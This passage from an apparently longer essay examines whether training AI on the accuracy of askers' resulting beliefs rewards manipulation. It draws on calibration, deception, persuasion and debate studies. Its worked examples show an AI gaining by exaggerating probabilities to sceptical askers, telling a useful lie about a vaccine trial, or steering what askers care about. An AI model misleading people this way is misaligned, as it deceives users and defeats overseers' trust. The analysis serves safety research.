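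*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) corrects the wording after the model has answered. Several language models estimate how confident the answer sounds. The method compares those estimates with how often such answers are right, then rewrites the answer with phrases that convey the corrected confidence. The same models then assess the rewritten answer to measure the improvement. A good result therefore shows that the wording conveys the intended confidence to those models, but people might interpret it differently.

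### Listeners who accept or reject

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a simpler listener, who only accepts or rejects an answer. A model answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A second model judged from the phrasing alone whether to accept each response, with the answer itself blanked out so that it couldn't use its own knowledge. Training then favoured some results over others:

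> right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right but rejected > wrong but accepted.

In a test with only five human listeners, the number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 of 79 questions to 17 of 78, while the number of right answers went from 31 to 30. The researchers left out questions whose answers the listeners already knew, so this test, too, concerns people who depend entirely on the AI.

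It does include a useful comparison with training on correctness alone. On a separate set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a judging model rated 27% of the untrained model's answers truthful, 39% after training on correctness and 55% after training with the listener. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%, partly because the model more often said it didn't know. The training also affected the model's tone. When asked in what month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December, explained "Pearl Harbor. Duh." and gave its confidence as 100%.

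LACIE treats rejecting a wrong answer and accepting a right one as equally good because its goal is well-placed trust. This is a weakness if the goal is to inform people. An asker who rejects a wrong answer is little or no better informed than before, while one who accepts a right answer may have learned something. A model that knew nothing and always sounded unsure would do well by LACIE's standard.

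The idea of choosing words for their effect on a listener is older than language models. In the *rational speech act* model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, the speaker's utility is

> log L(s | u) − cost(u),

where L(s | u) is the probability that the listener gives to the true state s after hearing the utterance u. The first term is the logarithmic score on the listener's belief, and the second stands for the effort of speaking. Suppose a cupboard contains a white tablet, a white capsule and a pink tablet, and the asker needs the white tablet. "Take the white one" is true but leaves them at 0.5, for a score of −0.69. "Take the white tablet" brings them to certainty and a score of 0, so the speaker prefers it as long as saying "tablet" instead of "one" adds less than 0.69 to the cost. A check on whether each statement is true can't tell them apart.

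*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) trained a speaker along these lines and tested whether its listener models predicted how well people would identify birds from descriptions alone. The paper concludes that descriptions that worked for the listener models also worked for people, although the test covered only five species.

### Buyers and students

In the versions so far, the score depends on a reader's answer to one question. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tracks several beliefs through a whole conversation. In one of its four settings, an AI seller describes a house with five features to an AI buyer. After each remark, a language model estimates what the buyer believes about every feature. *Belief misalignment* is the gap between those beliefs and the truth.

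An earlier measure was based only on how far a remark moved the listener's belief. Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer starts with a 0.5 probability that it has one. A false claim that it does might raise that to 0.95, and an honest denial might lower it to 0.05. The belief moves by 0.45 both times, but the gap to the truth is 0.95 after the lie and 0.05 after the honest reply. If the seller never mentions the garage, the gap stays at 0.5, so measuring the gap also detects omissions, which a claim-by-claim check would miss.

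Belief misalignment matched people's judgements of deception more closely than the four older measures in the comparison. By the paper's count, the models deceived the listener in about 26% of their turns even when their instructions were harmless. Training against belief misalignment reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other models trained to follow instructions. But the buyers were language models with no reason for suspicion, whereas a human buyer would be more wary of an estate agent. The formal version of the listener also has a built-in assumption that each stated fact is very probably true.

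Tutoring programs come closer to scoring what people can do with an answer. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trains an AI tutor that talks a simulated student through a problem. Afterwards the student model attempts the problem K times, and the tutor's main reward is the share of correct attempts:

> r = (number of correct solutions) / K.

The tutor can earn this reward by giving the student the answer, so it earns a second reward when other language models judge its teaching to be good. If the second reward has no weight, the tutor would probably give many answers away. If it far outweighs the first, the student may solve fewer problems but learn more about how to solve them.

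Any objective that scores the asker's beliefs has a milder version of this problem. Someone who copies "70%" from an answer gets the same score as someone who understands why the chance is 70%, as long as nobody asks them anything else. Asking a related question that the answer didn't mention would distinguish them. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) shows how far current methods are from such a test. It trains a tutor to make remarks that would probably lead a simulated student to reply correctly, and leaves testing real students and measuring what they remember later to future work.

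### Whose beliefs count

The formula S(f(x, z), y) does not specify who the reader is, and the choice of reader determines both the resources scoring requires and which answers score well.

| Reader | How to obtain the belief | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual asker | Ask for a probability before and after the answer | Somebody's time for every answer | Too expensive for most training |
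| A simulated reader | Have a model read the text and make a forecast | Computing, plus human data to check the model | May not misread texts as people do |
| An idealised reader | Calculate what someone following fixed rules would conclude | Very little | Overlooks ordinary misunderstandings |

Testing a system on real readers is feasible even where training on them isn't. Band and colleagues paid 85 cents for each human judgement, based on a wage of $17 an hour. Their test with human readers needed only about 3,000 judgements, which comes to roughly $2,600. Their final training step used 768,000 texts (1,500 rounds of 512). Having people judge all of them would have cost about $650,000, or twice that if the readers had also stated their beliefs beforehand.

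People also need a reason to report their beliefs accurately. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" always paid $2. An evaluator who thought a program had a 60% chance of being correct could expect $5.80 by claiming certainty and only $3.20 by claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues designed the payments to discourage hedging, and warn against treating the stated confidences as true probabilities. To get usable beliefs from askers, a developer would also have to pay them by a proper scoring rule.

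Simulated readers avoid these costs, but they have to make the kinds of mistakes people make. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients took in far more from GPT-4o than real people did. Recent work tries to make simulations more lifelike. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user partly on 2,155 conversations in which real users had explained how they interpreted the assistant's replies. This is close to the data a reader model needs, although the paper uses it to produce realistic conversations rather than to score beliefs. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a simulated user to rate each reply as real users would. An assistant trained on those ratings would be optimized for simulated approval, however accurate the ratings were.

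Another route is to build known human errors into the reader. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) rewards a language model for ending up with the belief that a mathematical model of human judgement predicts. One such model, named after the economist David Grether, uses

> posterior odds = (prior odds)^b × (strength of the evidence)^a.

If both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose someone thinks they have a disease with probability 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then reads evidence that is four times as likely if they have it. By Bayes' rule, they should end at 0.5. A reader who underweights the starting odds (b = 0.5) ends at 0.67, and one who underweights the evidence (a = 0.5) ends at 0.33. The training draws both exponents at random between 0.5 and 1.5, so the language model learns to imitate many kinds of reader, though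 none of them may closely resemble a particular asker.

An AI could also use the asker's beliefs to write a better answer without being scored on them. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a simulator tracks what an imaginary user believes and wants, and an assistant that can see this record writes the replies. A second assistant learns from those replies without seeing the record, so it has to infer what the user believes and wants from the conversation. This may well produce clearer answers, but the training doesn't check whether a user ended up believing something true.

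Using an idealised reader takes the fewest resources and brings the objective closest to scoring the answer itself. If the reader can recover the AI's forecast from any wording, then f(x, z) always equals p, and the two objectives are the same again. An AI trained for such a reader could keep telling patients that a biopsy was "positive" even if they misunderstood, whereas training on what patients actually conclude would give it a reason to write that the doctors had found cancer.

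## Whether scoring beliefs rewards manipulation

The charge that an asker-graded objective rewards manipulation rests on three claims:

1. The score rewards accurate beliefs, however the AI produced them.
2. Some dishonest answers produce more accurate beliefs than any honest answer would.
3. A capable enough system trained on this score will therefore find those answers and give them.

Manipulation here means changing somebody's beliefs through false statements, or through means that bypass their judgement, such as fear or misplaced trust.

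The first claim follows from how the score is defined. The text z affects the score S(f(x, z), y) only through the reader's forecast f. Two answers that leave the asker with the same probabilities therefore get the same score, even if one is honest and the other is a lie. The two extra terms in Band and colleagues' reward don't change this, because neither measures whether the text is true.

The charge is still narrower than the one against approval objectives. Under a proper scoring rule, when the answer can't affect the outcome, the AI gains nothing by leaving the asker with a belief it considers false about the scored question. Such a score wouldn't help a seller who wants customers to overrate a product. The charge applies to true conclusions that the asker reaches by bad means, and to anything the score doesn't cover.

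### An asker who moves halfway

Take again an asker who moves only halfway towards any probability the AI states. This one starts at 0.5, and the AI believes 0.7.

| Stated probability | Asker's belief afterwards | Expected loss on the asker's belief | Expected loss on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

As before, the two scores favour different numbers. The asker ends up sharing the AI's real belief only because the AI misreported it.

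If an asker starts at b and moves a fraction w of the way, the best probability to state is

> b + (p − b)/w,

where p is the AI's real belief. The less the asker trusts the AI, the more it pays to exaggerate. For the asker who moves halfway, "100%" is the best thing to say about anything the AI believes at 0.75 or more, so the answer no longer separates fairly likely claims from near-certain ones. An asker who noticed that many "100%" claims were false might then move only a quarter of the way, and "100%" would become the best statement for everything from 0.625 up. For an asker who trusts the AI too much, the incentive is to understate. Someone who hears "70%" and jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 has a w of 2, and the AI would do best by telling them 60%.

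Whether this counts as deception depends partly on what the asker knows. If they have learned that "90%" from this AI means 0.7, the number is an odd convention that doesn't mislead them. But people forward answers, and a second reader who takes the 90% at face value has an expected loss of 0.25.

The asker may also be right to discount the AI's forecast. Someone who has just looked at the sky knows something the AI doesn't, and an exaggerated forecast would partly override that knowledge. Their beliefs would then be less accurate on average, which would lower the AI's score if it is based on real outcomes. Training on outcomes therefore rewards exaggeration only when askers discount forecasts more than they should.

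An honest answer can sometimes do as well as the lie. If the AI says "70%" and gives reasons good enough for the asker to accept the number, the expected loss is 0.21, the same as after the lie. If the reasons bring the asker only four-fifths of the way, to 0.66, the lie's expected loss is lower by 0.0016. So the second claim holds when no available honest answer can bring the asker all the way to 70%. Better honest explanations shrink the advantage of lying but don't turn it into a disadvantage, and the lie needs only one number, while the explanation may need several paragraphs.

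### One false belief to correct several others

The AI can also mislead the asker about one thing to inform them about others. Suppose someone doubts five true statements about a vaccine. An honest explanation would raise the probability they give each statement to 0.5. If the AI instead falsely tells them that their own doctor ran the trial, they trust the results and give each statement a probability of 0.9, but they also give the false claim a probability of 0.95.

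The honest answer has a total Brier loss of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, assuming the asker would have given the claim about the doctor almost no credence without the lie. The lie has a loss of 5 × 0.01 on the statements and 0.95², or about 0.90, on the claim about the doctor, for a total of about 0.95. The lie scores better even though the false belief counts against it. With three statements, honesty would score better. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident errors more heavily, so honesty narrowly wins with five statements and loses with six. If the asker became completely certain of the false claim, the logarithmic loss would be infinite, and no number of corrected beliefs could make up for it.

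Philosophers know this problem from *epistemic consequentialism*, the family of views on which the right belief is the one that best promotes something valuable, such as accuracy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* gives an example from Richard Fumerton. A person with no evidence that God exists comes to believe it anyway, because the belief improves their chance of a grant from a religious funding agency, and the grant will let them learn many truths. Most people would say the belief is unjustified, no matter how many truths the person learns as a result.

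Hilary Greaves devised a case with explicit numbers. Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten comes out with a probability of one half. If she is certain that the child is not there, all ten come out. Believing her eyes gives Emily an expected Brier loss of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 on the children in the summerhouse. Denying that the child is there gives her a loss of 1 but lets her predict the other ten correctly, with no further loss.

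Konek and Levinstein (2017) reply in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that a state of belief and an act that produces it should be judged by different standards, and that rational belief depends on the standard for states. This may resolve Emily's case, since she can simply believe what she sees. It doesn't help a designer, because an AI's answer is an act that produces beliefs in somebody else, and the score ranks answers by their results.

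The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to such cases. Some consequentialists look for a version of the view that forbids the trade, and then have to explain why it still counts as consequentialism. Others accept the trade and have to explain why it seems so wrong. Similarly, a designer could accept that the score will sometimes favour a useful lie, or could reject any answer that makes one of the asker's scored beliefs worse. The second option would also reject an honest answer that corrects nine misconceptions and accidentally creates a small one.

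### Choosing the questions and fooling the reader

A developer can score only some of an asker's beliefs, so the AI may gain by *teaching to the test*. If nobody checks what the asker believes about their doctor, the lie about the vaccine trial has a loss of only 0.05. Drawing the questions at random after the answer, from a wide pool that includes the doctor, would raise that loss again. The trade-off would remain, because the AI would still weigh the same gains against the same loss.

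A fair choice of questions can also be open to influence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed judging social practices, such as legal systems and rules about speech, by how much true belief they produce. This is perhaps the closest relative of asker-graded scoring in philosophy. He counted only beliefs that answer questions the person is interested in, which sounds sensible, since nobody wants credit for teaching people the number of bricks in a wall. But an AI scored this way could gain by changing what the asker is interested in. It might lead someone who was worried about a bank's future towards the bank's history, where it can give near-certain answers. (Goldman's own scale would cause another problem, since it values a belief of strength x in a true claim at x, which is the linear score and so rewards overconfidence.)

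When an AI writes text that a reader model misreads in the AI's favour, it exploits the model rather than manipulating the asker, but the asker can end up just as badly informed.

Training with a reader model can also leave out an incentive that real askers would create. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, so those readers had no earlier belief that would lead them to only partly accept an answer. The good results with those readers therefore don't show whether training on sceptical people would teach a model to exaggerate.

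### Two incentives that add up

An answer can still affect the outcome when beliefs are scored, though Band and colleagues assume it can't. On questions like the one about the bank, the AI still has an incentive to move the outcome, which can combine with the incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose a sceptical public, like the earlier asker, moves halfway from 50% to whatever probability the AI announces. An event has a 70% chance of happening if the public believes 70%, and that chance rises two points for every ten-point rise in the public's belief. A world-graded AI would score best by announcing 70%, which would leave the public at 60% and the true probability at 68%, about two points below the announcement. An asker-graded AI would score best by announcing 100%, which would leave the public at 75% and the true probability at 71%. Part of this exaggeration makes up for the public's scepticism,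 and the rest makes the event easier to predict.

### What persuasion experiments can tell us

The third claim, that a capable system will use dishonest methods, is a prediction about training. The largest experiments on AI and belief change had a different target, which was agreement with a stance that researchers had assigned to the AI. They still provide some evidence about which methods change people's beliefs.

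Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They measured how far each conversation moved opinion, and used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims the AIs made. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. It also made several models less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% under other instructions.

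Selecting for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open models from the Llama family, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product. The models became persuasive by saying a lot, and the more they said, the more of it was wrong. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. False claims also didn't add to persuasiveness once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

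This is mildly reassuring about an asker-graded objective, since a system apparently doesn't need to lie to change somebody's mind. But lying didn't make the system less persuasive either. A score on the asker's final belief would also fail to penalize lies if it covered only the conclusion, because false arguments for a true conclusion would score as well as true ones. The experiment also can't show whether people ended up better informed, because most political stances have no correct answer to check against.

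People do little to check such arguments themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

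Across the 13 conditions in two of the experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. An asker's report of having learned something therefore can't replace checking their beliefs.

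The timing of the check also affects the score. Among participants whom the researchers contacted again, mostly about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A score taken right after an answer would give full credit for changes that mostly fade. Scoring later would fix this, but few developers can wait months for each reward.

### Opponents who expose bad arguments

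If readers can't catch false arguments alone, an opponent might help by pointing them out. In *debate*, two AIs argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for an answer it has been given, right or wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) optimised both debaters and consultants for the judge's preference. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because wrong consultants gained more from the optimisation than right ones.

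Rewarding the AI for winning the judge's agreement therefore helped judges in debate and hurt them in consultancy. The paper describes the debate result as weak evidence that optimal debate would bring out the truth. The consultancy result doesn't transfer directly to an asker-graded objective, because an AI scored on the judge's accuracy would have no reason to argue for an answer it thought was wrong. But it does show that a judge has little protection against a single skilled adviser with different aims.

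Results from other debates are mixed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that early experiments on reading comprehension often found no improvement over simple baselines. It proposes that the AIs cooperate to reduce their disagreement to smaller points that a weak judge can verify, instead of each trying to win.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before the debate, as an asker-graded score for improvement would also have to. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value for that rise is 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of a real effect. Weaker AI models, as the title says, do not correct their judgments this way, so using one as the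 reader would give the wrong picture of how a good argument affects a person.

Debate may also protect people less as the systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in skill, debate succeeded most often, but all four games succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

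None of these studies rewarded an AI for the accuracy of a real asker's beliefs, so the third claim remains a prediction. They do show that current systems can change people's opinions much more than experts do, and that people don't reliably notice when the supporting claims are false. If a system could gain by being dishonest, the asker would do little to resist it.

### Requiring honest numbers

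Designers might use asker-graded scoring but give the AI credit for the asker's understanding only when its answer states its real probabilities. Adding a world-graded score as a second term doesn't quite enforce this restriction. For the asker who moves halfway, if the stated number and the asker's belief have equal weight, the AI scores best by stating 74%. Giving the stated number ten times the weight lowers this to about 70.5%. As with Chan's audits, no finite weight brings it to the honest number.

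A firm rule would work better. The developer could train the forecast on outcomes alone, freeze it, and require the answer to include it. The AI would then have to tell the sceptical asker "70%" instead of "90%". But it could still choose what else to say. It could add that events like this have happened the last three times, which may be true, only because saying so moves this asker from 0.6 to 0.7. The rule would stop the AI from misstating its forecast, but the AI would still have a reason to choose its emphasis, order and tone for their effect on the asker.

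### A predictor and an explainer

The forecast and the explanation could also come from different systems. One system predicts a probability and is scored against the world. The other explains the prediction to the asker and is scored by how closely the asker's resulting belief matches that probability. This provides the missing way to score explanations of an answer that wasn't written for the asker.

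It also removes part of the outcome problem. If the predictor has fixed its forecast at 0.7, the explainer's loss is (f − 0.7)². Frightening depositors until they believe 0.95 would give it a loss of 0.0625, and the bank's failure would not reduce that loss. The predictor might still gain by influencing events, unless it is a counterfactual oracle or is trained in some other way that ignores its effects on them.

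However, the explainer is still scored only on the asker's belief. It would still tell the sceptical asker 90% unless a rule required it to report the predictor's number. It would also argue against an asker's better belief whenever the predictor was wrong, because its score doesn't depend on the outcome. The arrangement does help contain the manipulation, since the explainer can be a much weaker system than the predictor, and an asker or auditor can compare its text with the forecast it was supposed to explain.

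### Taking the asker out of the score

A developer could record how an asker responds to texts, turn the record into a frozen reader model, and score every answer using that model. The real asker's belief then could not affect the score, so the AI would have no incentive to control that belief, in the sense that *Agent Incentives* defines with causal diagrams.

Scoring the AI on a frozen copy of the asker may change nothing on a single answer. An accurate copy of the sceptical asker also moves halfway, so the AI says "90%" to the copy, and the real asker reads the same 90%. The more accurate the copy, the less it changes the AI's behaviour. Freezing helps more over many conversations, because an AI scored on the real asker could gain by making them more trusting or easier to predict next time, whereas the copy never changes.

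Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat such frozen models as a special case of a more general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A *path-specific objective* rewards the system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate the reward, the developer works out what state the delicate part would have been in after some default action, and scores the system's real action as if the delicate part were in that state.

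In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. The path-specific objective calculates the score as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. But the agent also has no reason to prevent the person from falling in by accident, and if that happens, it takes the short route.

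This is hard to apply to an asker-graded objective, because the asker's belief is both the thing to protect and the thing to improve. If every path through that belief were cut, no answer could change the score. The developer would have to separate the asker's trust in the AI from their belief about the question, perhaps by treating the trust as delicate and letting the AI influence the belief. The lie about the doctor and the vaccine trial would then not improve the score, since it works by raising trust, but neither would a truthful account of the AI's past accuracy. And the AI would still tell the sceptical asker 90%, because this exaggeration works without changing their trust.

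Farquhar and colleagues also point out that experiments alone can establish how much of an effect passed through the delicate part only when the effect occurs within a single step. Otherwise, developers need extra assumptions or a simulation. This makes the method harder to apply to conversations, where one reply changes how the asker interprets the next. They add that the method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. In a test with the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Interests drifted even under random recommendations, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

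### Measuring understanding without training on it

In the simplest combination, developers train the AI only on world-graded scores, then test from time to time what readers conclude from its answers. If patients keep misreading "positive", the developers find out and can address it.

How far this avoids the incentive depends on what they do next. If they generate many versions and release the one that scores best on readers' beliefs, they are selecting for what they left out of training. The persuasion experiments show that selection alone can make a model more persuasive. In the 2025 study, the reward model only picked among replies, yet it raised the effect of one small Llama model from about 6 points to 9. Choosing once between two finished versions is much weaker selection than choosing among a dozen replies at every turn, so an occasional test probably adds little pressure. A company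 that ran such tests every week and always kept the winner would add much more.

### The dilemma

Every combination has some version of the same problem. An AI has a reason to choose the clearer "the doctors found cancer" over "the biopsy was positive" only if it considers what the patient will believe, and then it is aiming at the patient's beliefs.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* has a theorem that makes this more precise. On the paper's definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its score. Without such a path through the asker's belief, the AI cannot intend for the asker to understand or to be misled.

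Aiming to change someone's beliefs is not wrong in itself. Teachers do it, and we object only when they lie to their pupils or frighten them. The difficulty is in writing rules about which means are allowed. The AI has only the rules its designers wrote down, without the conscience, colleagues and reputation that restrain a teacher. Rules such as "state your real probability" prohibit some bad means, but a capable system would have a reason to look for the ones the rules don't cover.

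The best reply is that the designers can aim at the asker's understanding without having the running system aim at it. Designers would study how readers respond and turn the results into general rules, such as naming the disease in plain words, giving probabilities in a standard format, and putting dangerous drug interactions first. They would then score the AI on whether it followed the rules and whether its claims were true. An individual asker's beliefs would not affect the score, but the answers would be clearer because the rules were written with askers in mind. People would also read each rule before adopting it. If the research found that sceptical readers do best when the AI adds twenty points to every forecast, the designers could recognise that as lying and reject the rule.

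That safeguard works only for rules that people can read. If designers instead train the AI on thousands of example texts that left readers well informed in tests, the AI could learn to exaggerate because exaggeration helped texts do well in those tests. No written rule would show this, and nobody would have approved it.

Fixed rules also can't cover every asker's situation. A rule can require the AI to mention drug interactions, but which interaction matters depends on what this person takes, already knows and has just misunderstood. To adapt, the AI has to choose its wording by predicting how the asker will interpret it. The designers could score that choice on a frozen reader model, but an accurate model would bring back the problem of the sceptical asker and the 90%. They could also have the AI imitate good human explainers, who adapt to their listeners. A capable system might then learn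 the explainers' aim as well as their style, and it would be trying to influence the asker's beliefs even though its score didn't refer to them.
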